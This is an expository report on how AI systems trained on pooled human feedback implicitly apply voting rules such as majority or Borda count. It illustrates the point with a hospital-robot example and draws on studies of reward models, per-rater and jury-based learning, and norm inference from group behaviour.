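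An AI trained to minimise squared error on pooled approvals and objections learns the share of signals that were approvals. If three nurses approve and two object, it settles on 0.6. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, more generally, a model fitted this way to ratings from people it can't tell apart learns the average of their ratings. Cross-entropy, another common measure of error, gives the same result for yes/no signals.

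A filter like STAR's must either permit or block an action, so the robot needs a cut-off for the estimate. If it permits everything above one half, it enforces the majority's norm, and other cut-offs correspond to other voting rules. In a team of five, for example, a cut-off just above 0.8 gives every member a veto. This protects minorities but makes the robot sensitive to mistakes. If each nurse presses the wrong button one time in ten, a veto rule blocks 41 per cent of the actions that all five accept, while a majority rule blocks less than 1 per cent of them.

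The estimate of 0.6 shows that the team is split, but not how. Three nurses might always approve and two never, or all five might approve on six days out of ten. The filter then discards even the evidence of a split, since 0.6 and 1.0 both pass. If developers take the majority vote before training, the learner gets no information about the split.

Voting on one action at a time can also produce a set of norms that nobody on the team holds. Suppose each of three nurses objects to a different action.

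| | Reads names aloud | Overtakes patients | Enters without knocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse | Unacceptable | Permissible | Permissible |
| Second nurse | Permissible | Unacceptable | Permissible |
| Third nurse | Permissible | Permissible | Unacceptable |
| Share approving | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

All three actions pass, so the robot does all of them, even though each nurse objects to at least one. If any one of these nurses had taught it alone, it would have avoided at least one of the three. Pooling can also rule out every action. If each nurse accepts only one of three possible actions, and each accepts a different one, every action gets a third of the votes and none passes. The robot then has nothing it may do, which STAR assumes will never happen.

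### When teammates keep quiet

These calculations assume that everyone responds. People who are busy, or standing next to their supervisor, often don't.

Suppose two of three teammates object to an action, but each voices that objection only half the time, and the robot counts silence as approval. The recorded rate of objection is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The robot therefore estimates that two thirds of the team approve, and the action passes despite the majority's objection.

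If a share m of the team objects to an action and each objector speaks up with probability s, the robot records objections at a rate of ms. A majority filter blocks the action only if ms is more than one half. When two thirds of the team object, each objector must speak up more than three quarters of the time for the filter to block the action. If objectors speak up less than half the time, the filter won't block the action even when the whole team objects, except by chance in a small sample.

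TAMER's remedy is to learn nothing from silence. This works if people who approve are as likely to signal as people who object. If approvers signal with probability a, the share of approvals among the recorded signals is

(1 − m)a / [(1 − m)a + ms]

If both sides signal at equal rates, this equals 1 − m, the true share who approve. If the rates differ, the side that signals more often counts for too much, as in the team split 3 to 2. If people only press a button to complain, every recorded signal is an objection, and one determined nurse can block an action that everyone else on the ward accepts.

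A robot that counts silence as approval could correct its estimate if it knew how often objectors speak up. If they speak up half the time, a recorded objection rate of 1/3 means the true rate is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. To learn how often objectors speak up, the robot would have to ask people directly about some of the actions they had let pass in silence.

### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

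Developers of chatbots more often ask people which of two answers they prefer. The usual reward model for such data is the Bradley-Terry model, the one that researchers used to rank bad behaviour by severity. It gives each option a a reward u(a) and assumes that someone prefers a to b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Training picks the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula describes one set of values plus random error. If 60 per cent of people choose a over b, the fitted rewards differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The model would learn the same difference from one person who slightly prefers a and chooses it 60 per cent of the time. The model cannot represent a group in which three people firmly want a and two firmly want b.

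Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input. In pooled data, this includes the rater's identity. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of the students who rate it come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grant out. This spares most students a little reading, but low-income students may miss out on the grant and be unable to afford college.

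They also prove which voting rule pooling applies. If developers sample all pairs of options equally often, collect unlimited data and let the model assign any reward to any option, the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to each of the other options, added up over those options. (Siththaranjan and colleagues use an average instead of a sum, which gives the same ranking.)

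The proof uses the fact that in the best-fitting model, each option's predicted total of wins over all opponents equals the total people actually gave it. An option's predicted total rises with its reward, so an option with more wins must get a higher reward. Developers often penalise large rewards as well, in which case the totals no longer match exactly but the ranking stays the same.

### An option that beats every rival and still loses

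Suppose a robot has supplies for a sleeping patient. It could leave them by the bed (A), leave them at the desk (B) or come back in an hour (C). Sixty per cent of the staff rank the options A, B, C. The other 40 per cent don't want a robot in the room and rank the options B, C, A.

A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin, so a majority prefers A to anything else on offer. Everyone prefers B to C. The Borda counts are

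- A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- B: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4
- C: 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.4

Fitting the model to these figures gives rewards of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. B has the highest reward, so a robot trained on the pooled comparisons will leave the supplies at the desk.

| Comparison | Staff who prefer the first option | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
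| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model gives each option only one number, so it can't reproduce all three results. It raises B's reward to account for B's unanimous win over C, and as a result it wrongly ranks B above A.

Although C is nobody's first choice, A would have won 60 to 40 if the developers had never offered it. People also have a reason to answer tactically, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If two thirds of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 1.0 and A wins. Nurses who had worked this out could steer the robot without lying about their favourite.

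Still, B isn't obviously the wrong choice. With B instead of A, 60 per cent of the staff get an option one place lower in their ranking, and the other 40 per cent avoid their worst option. A team that discussed the matter might well agree on B. But here the compromise results from how the robot's developers fitted the model, not from a decision they made, and most of them probably don't know that their method works like a vote.

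### What comparisons leave out

Pooled rewards rank options by their average benefit to people if the hidden differences between people affect every option in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this under mild conditions.

The pooled model may not rank options by their average value, even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average in every comparison. In one of the paper's examples, 60 per cent of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety per cent value option b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values option c at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and majorities prefer a to b, a to c and b to c. But the pooled model ranks options by Borda count, which here adds up the shares of people who prefer an option to each of the others. Option a scores 1.2, because 60 per cent prefer it to b and 60 per cent prefer it to c. Option b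 scores 1.3, because 40 per cent prefer it to a and 90 per cent prefer it to c, so the model ranks b first.

Comparisons between options can't always show which option is better on average, however they are analysed. Suppose option a is worth 0 to everybody, and half of the people prefer b to a. If b is worth 3 to its supporters and −1 to its opponents, it is better than a on average. If it is worth 1 and −3, it is worse. Both cases produce the same comparisons, split 50–50. Ratings on a scale would distinguish them, provided people used the scale in the same way.

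Siththaranjan and colleagues also used real training data to measure the effect of pooling. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in some pairs and the less harmful answer in others, but the reward model isn't given the criterion used for each pair. The researchers trained one reward model on the helpfulness judgements, one on the harmlessness judgements and one on both. They tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

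| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt | Agreed with raters about which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the helpfulness but lost much of the caution. A harmful answer often beats a refusal by a wide margin on helpfulness, and when the judgements are counted together, those wins can outweigh the losses on safety. These raters differed in their instructions, not their values, but the model would combine the judgements of two groups of nurses with different norms in the same way.

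### Unanimous preferences that the model reverses

The Borda result assumes that the model can give each option any reward. Real reward models can't do this, because they have to score answers they have never seen, and they do so using features of the answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, a linear model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the features and training sets only the weights. It tests such models against two standards from voting theory.

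- Pareto optimality: if every person ranks a above b, the result should too.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model is able to produce that ranking, it should.

Borda count meets Pareto optimality but not majority consistency, as the supplies example shows. Ge and colleagues prove that linear Bradley-Terry models fail both, as does any other linear model that developers fit by minimising a standard convex loss.

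Pooling can overturn a preference that everybody shares, which seems odd. The three options at the start of Ge and colleagues' proof help explain why this happens. The first feature could be how much faster than usual the robot moves, and the second how polite it is.

| | Speed | Politeness | Score from three nurses (weights 1 and 1) | Score from two nurses (weights −2 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
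| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five nurses value politeness. They differ over speed, so three rank the options a, b, c and two rank them c, b, a. The best Bradley-Terry fit to these rankings spaces the three rewards evenly, which with these features requires a politeness weight of exactly zero. Speed gets a weight of about 0.27.

Now the robot considers a new option that is slightly slower than c (speed −0.1) and slightly more polite (politeness 0.2). The three nurses would score it 0.1 and the other two would score it 0.4, so everyone prefers it to c. The pooled model scores it −0.027 and ranks it below c. The model has only a few weights, and fitting the nurses' disagreement about speed leaves none to represent what they agree on.

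The full counterexample, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also sets out, has six options in the training data itself. Every voter ranks one of them above another, but the model ranks those two the other way round. Ge and colleagues also construct a linear rule that meets both standards. It has to use more than which option the majority prefers in each pair, because they prove that any linear rule based only on majority preferences must sometimes reverse a unanimous one.

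The proofs show that these failures can occur, but not how often. Developers of large reward models also train the features along with the weights, which gives the model more room to fit what people agree on. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers some evidence that the failures also occur outside invented cases. Its algorithm for learning linear rewards violated both standards less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model, on real as well as synthetic preferences. It isn't known whether the algorithm would work for non-linear models. Developers may also be able to reduce the effect of near-duplicate options. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), researchers showed in 2025 that a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss can meet a standard of robustness to such "clones".

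### How far pooling can fall short on average

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average satisfaction a method can lose. They assume that each option is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that each person's choices follow a separate Bradley-Terry model. As with the teachers that an agent chose between, β sets how reliably people pick what they prefer. Pooling fits a single model to everyone's choices, in effect inventing what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user". A method's distortion is the average value of the best option divided by the average value of what the method picks, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means that the method always does as well as the best option.

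Some loss is unavoidable. If each person supplies a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

for some population. With β = 5, someone who stands to gain everything from one option and nothing from another picks the better one 99 per cent of the time. The formula gives 2.5, so even the best method can end up with about 40 per cent of the achievable average.

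The bound gets worse as people become more reliable, because people with a high β make very few mistakes. Those mistakes reveal how strongly people feel, as they did for the agents that chose their own teachers.

For large β, the distortion of ordinary RLHF is at least about β, twice the unavoidable minimum. An alternative called Nash Learning from Human Feedback achieves the minimum by looking for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat, on average, in a head-to-head vote. In the supplies example it would choose A, which wins every head-to-head vote.

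The gap widens when developers limit how far a chatbot can move from the model they started with, as they normally do. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. If the two answers in each comparison are related instead of drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in both cases.

These are worst cases across all possible populations, and the loss on a real ward may be much smaller. Average satisfaction is also not quite what a robot needs to learn a norm, since a nurse can prefer one action while accepting that the other is allowed.

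### An experiment with 1,095 raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of pooling method matters in an actual chatbot, which proofs can't show. They trained the same models on the same people's ratings but combined the ratings in different ways.

In the study, 1,095 people from the United States and Germany each read five exchanges with a chatbot, mostly about gender. They rated each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", giving 27,375 ratings in total. On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 answers. Many of the answers were offensive because they came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes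 in patriarchy.

The raters disagreed in 85.3 per cent of cases. Across the five qualities, the rate ranged from 84.5 per cent for sensitivity to 86.2 per cent for helpfulness. Any difference counted as disagreement, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree", so the figure shows that identical ratings were rare but doesn't measure how far apart the raters were.

People from the same demographic group didn't agree much about toxicity either. Ali and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

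| Group | Agreement about toxicity (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Women | 0.38 |
| Men | 0.38 |
| Liberals | 0.39 |
| Conservatives | 0.33 |
| White participants | 0.35 |
| Black participants | 0.44 |

They didn't calculate alpha between groups, but a regression shows how the groups differed on average. Men had 18 per cent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. If half of the women called an answer toxic, roughly 45 per cent of the men would. Country, age, politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27 per cent higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44 per cent higher odds than White participants. These differences are modest next to the disagreement within each group, so choosing one woman and one man to teach a robot would not capture most of the variety of judgements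 on a ward.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better- and worse-rated answers without a separate reward model. They combined the toxicity ratings in five ways. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

| How they combined the ratings | Change in toxicity |
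|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings and rounded | −0.229 |
| Took the most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Used one rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did, and six times as much as requiring consensus did. Ali and colleagues conclude that developers should treat disagreement as a meaningful signal rather than noise.

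### Did disagreement help, or did data?

The datasets also differ in size. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 toxicity ratings, while averaging, majority voting and using a single rater all leave one label per answer, or 1,761 in total. If toxicity ratings followed the overall pattern, full consensus would leave only about 260. Ali and colleagues note that consensus leaves fewer examples but don't report how many training pairs each method produced. Consensus may have performed poorly largely because it left so little data and removed every borderline case.

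Dataset size can't explain everything, because averaging did much better than majority voting with the same number of labelled answers. Averaging loses the disagreement between raters, since it reduces each answer's ratings to a single number just as voting does, but it still performed about as well as keeping every rating. It does retain information about degree. For example, ratings of 3, 4 and 5 average to 4, while a vote among them is a three-way tie.

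Majority voting probably did little better than using one rater largely because of ties. Two raters who disagree always tie, and three raters with five options can easily give three different answers. In these cases the "majority" label is a random pick from the ratings. With 20 raters per answer, the vote would have been far more informative. The experiment is good evidence against majority voting in very small panels, but weaker evidence against majority voting in general.

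Ties can matter a lot in a panel of three, as the Malaysian study of acceptable answers illustrates. When Chua and colleagues kept only the most accepted answer to each of the 107 prompts, they kept the first answer for 57 prompts, the second for 36 and the third for 14. Yet participants had accepted the second answer most often, 220 times against 212 for the first and 193 for the third. Chua and colleagues see this as a sign that picking a winner exaggerates its support. The order of the answers may explain most of the difference. If participants had accepted answers at random at their overall rate, and ties had gone to whichever answer came first, Chua and colleagues would have kept the first answer for about 56 prompts, the second for 31 and the third for 19.

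The rating scale had a similar effect in the experiment by Ali and colleagues. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it too had less data. Even so, the pattern suggests that a robot would learn less from its teachers if they could only press "permissible" or "unacceptable".

Another concern is that GPT-4o-mini judged the results by its own standard of toxicity, and two experts checked its scores on only 50 answers, with 85 per cent agreement. This matters most where the raters' standards differ. Models trained on Black participants' ratings scored 0.046 lower for emotional awareness than models trained on White participants' ratings, and those trained on conservatives' ratings scored 0.049 lower than those trained on liberals'. Black and conservative participants had rated the original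 answers more favourably, so they may have found the resulting models considerate, but we would have to ask them to know.

A model can also become less toxic without representing its raters better. A chatbot that replied "I'd rather not discuss that" to everything would score close to zero for toxicity but wouldn't represent any of the raters. If a third of the raters found an answer harmless, a model that avoids all such answers has followed the other two thirds, even if its developers kept every rating. To test whether keeping disagreement makes a model more representative, researchers could ask new members of each group whether they accept its answers, and check how often the least satisfied group does.

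Labels from one rater per answer achieved about 60 per cent of the largest reduction, but this doesn't show that an AI can learn a team's norms from one teammate. The rater changed from answer to answer, so the model still learned from a large crowd, and one person's strictness could offset another's leniency. If one person had labelled everything, the model would have learned that person's leanings too.

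### Majority labels and confident mistakes

Majority labels may also affect how certain a model is. HateXplain is a collection of 20,148 social media posts, each of which three people labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that the three disagreed about nearly half of the posts in the training set. For 42.6 per cent of the contested posts in the test set, all three thought the post was bad and disagreed only about whether it was hate speech or offensive.

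The annotators who disagreed seem to have put the threshold for hate in different places, as two nurses might differ over what counts as "unacceptable". Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason for their disagreement. They had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and in 73 per cent of the pairs who chose different labels for a boundary post, the highlighted words overlapped substantially. Some of these pairs marked exactly the same words.

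Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers based on BERT, a small language model. One learned from majority labels and one from the proportions of annotators who chose each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs at the end.

| Trained on | Accuracy where annotators agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed | Average confidence in its mistakes on boundary posts |
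|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Proportions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| Separate annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

Confidence is the probability that a classifier assigns to its own answer. The classifier trained on majority labels was the most confident when it was wrong. This is consistent with how those labels are made, since a 2-to-1 split and a unanimous verdict produce the same label. All three classifiers were about 69 per cent accurate overall, so a developer who checked only that figure would see no difference between them.

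The accuracy figures need some caution because they compare each classifier with one label per post. When annotators split 2 to 1, a classifier whose answer matches the minority label counts as wrong, so part of the drop in accuracy on contested posts comes from the scoring. Measuring confidence only on mistakes also makes any classifier seem overconfident. One that is 70 per cent confident and right 70 per cent of the time is still 70 per cent confident when it is wrong. The classifier trained on majority labels was probably overconfident, since it got only about 60 per cent of boundary posts right, but a proper test would compare its confidence with its accuracy on all the boundary posts.

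Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, they can't tell cultural differences from personal ones or rule out noise. They used one dataset and one family of models. They suspect, but didn't test, that the reward models in RLHF are overconfident for the same reason. Modelling each annotator separately made the classifier less sure of its mistakes, but its accuracy on contested posts that most of their annotators had labelled offensive fell from 45 per cent to 25 per cent. This drop may be partly because the method averaged all the annotators' outputs again before giving its answer.

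## Can an AI learn from a whole team without pooling its judgements?

A robot that has asked all five nurses can keep their answers separate and learn to predict what each nurse would say about a new action. Its developers can decide later how to combine the predictions. The robot can also infer the ward's norms without asking the nurses, by observing how staff behave and how they react to one another.

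### A prediction for each rater

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained models to predict how each rater would label a text. They tested three designs, all built on BERT.

- Ensemble: each rater has a separate model, which learns only from that rater's labels.
- Multi-label: one model produces a list of outputs, one for each rater.
- Multi-task: all raters share the part of the model that represents the text, and each has a small classifier on top of it.

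When three people label a post, the multi-task model adjusts their three classifiers and leaves the other raters' classifiers unchanged. It also adjusts the part that all the classifiers share, so each rater's classifier benefits from posts that the rater never saw.

The main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen people had labelled the posts as hate speech or not, with at least three people labelling each post and each person labelling about 4,800 on average. To compare the designs with an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels, the researchers also took a majority vote of each design's predicted labels. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which are high only if a model finds most of the hateful posts and seldom flags the others.

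| Model | Predicting the majority label | Predicting individual raters' labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | Not tested | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The multi-task model predicted the majority label slightly better than the model trained on majority labels, and took hardly any longer to train. The ensemble did worst, probably because some of its models had few posts to learn from.

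Predicting each rater's label separately also shows where raters are likely to disagree. If a share p of the predicted votes are "hateful", their variance is p(1 − p), which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.24 for a 3 to 2 split. This variance matched the raters' actual disagreement better than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty. The variance averaged 0.170 when the multi-task model got the majority label wrong and 0.049 when the model got it right. A robot could use this variance to decide when to stop and ask, although the model also made some mistakes when its predicted votes were nearly unanimous.

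### When each person has given few ratings

No nurse will judge 4,800 actions for a robot. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had too few labels from some raters in a second dataset, in which 82 people labelled the emotions in Reddit posts. The multi-task model beat the majority-label model on only two of the six emotions tested. Of the 82 raters, 29 had labelled fewer than 1,000 of the training posts, and six fewer than 100. The emotions were also rare. Raters chose "fear" for 1.6 per cent of posts on average, so someone who had labelled 100 posts would have chosen it once or twice.

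When the researchers kept only the 53 raters who had each given more than 1,000 labels, the multi-task model did better on four of the six emotions, though the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. Unacceptable actions may be as rare on a ward as fearful posts were in the dataset, and a robot that ignored nurses who give little feedback would miss their judgements entirely.

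Another remedy is to model groups of like-minded raters. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measure how often each pair of raters agrees on the texts both have labelled, then sort the raters into clusters. Each cluster gets its own label for each text, usually by a majority vote among its members. The method needs only anonymous ID numbers for the raters, not information about their age, politics or background. In one dataset of Nigerian Pidgin posts, it sorted 11 raters into clusters of three, three and five.

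Belay and colleagues tested this on 40 datasets in 18 languages and report that it classified texts significantly better than majority voting or a model of each rater. But they scored the results against majority labels, so the improvement doesn't show that the clusters represent minorities well. They based the number of clusters on the smallest number of raters per text, preferring an odd number to avoid ties. Three clusters may contain two points of view or six, and within each cluster the majority still outvotes everyone else.

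All of these methods need records of who gave which rating, and developers often discard them. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public datasets of preferences between chatbot answers either have one annotator per item or merge several annotators' judgements into a single label. HelpSteer2 is an exception: it at first gave only the average of its annotators' scores but now includes the individual scores.

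### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses far fewer ratings per person by drawing on other people's ratings as well. Its dataset contains 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4, and most people rated only about 20 comments.

Their model works like a film recommendation service, which predicts whether someone will like a film from what similar viewers thought of it. It combines the text of a comment with the rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to, such as gender, race and political affiliation. They compared three versions on comments that nobody in the training data had rated, to see what each kind of information contributed.

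| What the model uses | Average error in predicting one person's rating |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.90 |
| Text and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
| Text, groups and the individual rater | 0.61 |

More than two thirds of the improvement came from knowing the individual, which fits the earlier finding that people in the same demographic group often disagree. Some of that gain may come just from learning how strict each person is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding only a fixed correction for each rater made predictions far more accurate. The improvement was largest for raters whose judgements the text-only model had predicted badly. The error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian raters.

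The developer then chooses whose predicted ratings count.

1. The developer fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by specifying what kind of person sits in each.
2. The system draws many juries that match the specification from the people in the dataset.
3. It predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
4. It reports the result of the median jury, along with how many juries would have decided differently.

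How a jury's seats are divided between groups can decide the outcome. Suppose 30 per cent of a hospital's day staff and 80 per cent of its night staff object to a robot that beeps at corners, and there are twice as many day staff. A jury that matched those numbers, with eight day and four night seats, would contain 5.6 objectors on average and would usually allow the beeping. With six seats each, the average would rise to 6.6 and the jury would usually forbid it. Pooling also gives each group a weight, but that weight depends on who happened to supply the data.

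Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the designs. Compared with juries that matched the dataset's make-up, these had 2.9 times as many seats for people who weren't White and 31.5 times as many for non-binary people. The moderators' juries changed the verdict on 14 per cent of comments. So who sits on a jury matters in practice, but the result doesn't establish which verdicts were right.

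The jurors never see the new comment, so the result depends on the model's predictions of how they would judge it. Taking the median protects against a few bad predictions, but not against an error that affects most jurors. When the model knows little about someone, it may rely too much on other people's judgements. The model would have to guess the views of a nurse who joined yesterday from her age, sex and background, which most people would resent. A ward of five nurses also doesn't need to sample jurors, since all five can serve on the jury.

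### Predicting how a group divides

Developers who don't know who gave which answer can still train a model to predict the share of people who would give each answer. The training requires these shares for many questions. This method pools the answers without taking a final vote, so the model can't predict who would object.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested how well such training carries over to new questions. The first dataset had 1,506 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans. For example, on a question about whether education spending should be a federal priority, 53.8 per cent chose "a top priority" and 3.9 per cent chose "should not be done". Jo trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, to give each answer a probability equal to its share of the responses.

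Jo measured the error with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability is on the wrong answers and how far those answers are from the right ones. The error averaged 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards on questions the model had not seen. Tuning the original model's confidence separately for each question reduced it to 0.11, but this requires knowing the real shares in advance.

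The training also carried over between subjects. When Jo trained the model on one of eight topics and tested it on the others, its predictions improved in almost every case. Some of the largest gains came from training on politics or COVID-19 and testing on trust in institutions, and from training on technology and testing on the culture around it. A robot trained on how staff divide over noise might therefore predict fairly well how they divide over interruptions, but less well how they divide over privacy.

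Open-ended answers were harder for the model. The second dataset came from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer questions such as what people read besides books. After training, the model still gave no matching answer to about 20 per cent of new questions, down from 30 per cent.

Training also changed the model in unintended ways. It did worse on a general knowledge test after learning survey answers, but better after learning *Family Feud* answers. The model trained on *Family Feud* also told jokes without a punchline and cut off about one short story in three. Jo offers only tentative explanations, and larger models may behave differently.

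A small team supplies little data of this kind. If three people rate each action, the recorded share of approval can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, whatever the split in the wider group. The model has to smooth out the jumps between these values by comparing similar actions, so it needs many actions even if each person rates only a few.

### Training for the worst-off group

An accurate forecast of disagreement doesn't protect a minority from an AI trained to please people on average. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring "minority regret", which is how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a model trained for it alone. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, build this concern into training. They sort people into groups with similar preferences, fit a reward model for each group, and train the AI to raise the reward of whichever group is doing worst:

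maximise over policies π: min over groups g of R_g(π)

A policy π is a way of choosing actions, and R_g(π) is the average reward that group g's model gives it. The result is a single AI for everyone and a reward model for each group.

Suppose the day shift gives a reward of 5 to leaving supplies by a patient's bed and 2 to leaving them at the desk, while the night shift gives 0 and 3. If 60 per cent of the staff work days, the bed has the higher average reward, 3 compared with 2.4. But the worst-off group gets 0 if the robot uses the bed and 2 if it uses the desk, so the robot should use the desk.

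However, comparisons between options show only differences in reward. If we add 4 to both of the night shift's rewards, making them 4 and 7, the model predicts the same choices from the night staff. But the lowest reward is now 4 for the bed and 2 for the desk, so the robot should use the bed. Developers who want to help the worst-off group must therefore first decide how to compare one group's rewards with another's, because the staff's choices don't show how to do this.

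The method also has to work out who belongs to which group. If two groups agree on 80 per cent of comparisons and someone answers five chosen at random, there is a 33 per cent chance that none of the answers will show which group that person belongs to. The method doesn't help a nurse whose objection nobody else shares, unless the developers allow her to be a group of one. If they do, a mistake in her few ratings can change what the robot does for everybody.

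### An agent that a whole community rewarded

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell and colleagues, 2001) describes Cobot, a program that took part in an online community called LambdaMOO and learned from its users, who talked and acted by typing text. Cobot could, for example, start a topic of conversation or introduce two users to each other, and anyone present could reward or punish it. Peter Stone, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on STAR.

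Over five months, 254 users gave Cobot 3,171 rewards and punishments. Cobot kept a separate model of each user's preferences and chose what to do by combining the models of the users who were present. Its behaviour could therefore change depending on who was there, and one user's strong preference didn't have to become a rule for everybody.

Cobot learned clear preferences for several users, but it received an average of only 12 or 13 signals per person, which is very little to learn from. Its users were also expressing what they liked, so combining their preferences would not necessarily produce a norm.

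### Learning from public sanctions

People who punish someone in public usually mean to enforce a rule. Vinitsky and colleagues (2023), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, let simulated agents see every sanction in their group. From these, each agent trained a classifier to predict which behaviour the group approves of, and it had a motive to punish in line with the group. Norms emerged without a teacher, and in some conditions they helped the agents overcome problems such as free-riding.

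The agents in these simulations create norms together, while a ward's robot has to join a group that already has them. As with voluntary feedback, the robot would mostly learn what the most vocal people object to. Watching a group instead of questioning it doesn't by itself prevent pooling, because the classifier still merges the reactions of everyone observed.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, have agents learn from compliance as well as from violations. An agent starts with a set of possible rules and updates its belief in each one by Bayes' rule:

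P(rule | behaviour) ∝ P(rule) × P(behaviour | rule)

Suppose a robot has to infer whether staff must wait behind slow patients in the corridor. Staff wait 95 per cent of the time if the rule exists, and 60 per cent of the time, out of politeness, if it doesn't. Each wait the robot sees multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and each overtaking divides them by 0.40/0.05, or 8. A single wait is therefore weak evidence for the rule, and it takes five to outweigh one overtaking.

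In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, newcomers quickly learned the norms of an existing population, and agents who began with different beliefs about the norms came to agree. But each agent was built to assume that one set of norms exists and that most others comply with it. This is the same consistency assumption as in STAR, although here the agent can learn from the whole group's behaviour.

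If the assumption is false, the robot can become confident in the wrong answer. Suppose half of the staff follow the rule and half don't recognise it. In 40 encounters, the robot would typically see 31 people wait and 9 overtake. Starting from even odds, it would calculate odds of about 87 to 1 against a rule, and would then overtake patients in front of staff who strongly object. To avoid this, it would have to consider a third possibility, that the ward has two norms, and keep track of who does what.

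### What language models miss when they watch

*NormGym*, the test in which a newcomer must infer a hidden rule, shows how far current language models are from learning this way. Li and colleagues wrote 50 rules about where agents may go, how they may move, how they queue, and how they share things like seats and doors. One rule allows agents to move only on even-numbered turns, and another requires agents in green shirts to leave by the bottom door. The rules are arbitrary so that models can't rely on norms they already know.

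The newcomer spends 200 turns in a simulated café with five to nine scripted agents, at least one of which ignores the rule. After each turn, the newcomer writes down what it believes the rule is. It then uses its last belief as a guide in new episodes, where the shortest route to its goal always breaks the rule.

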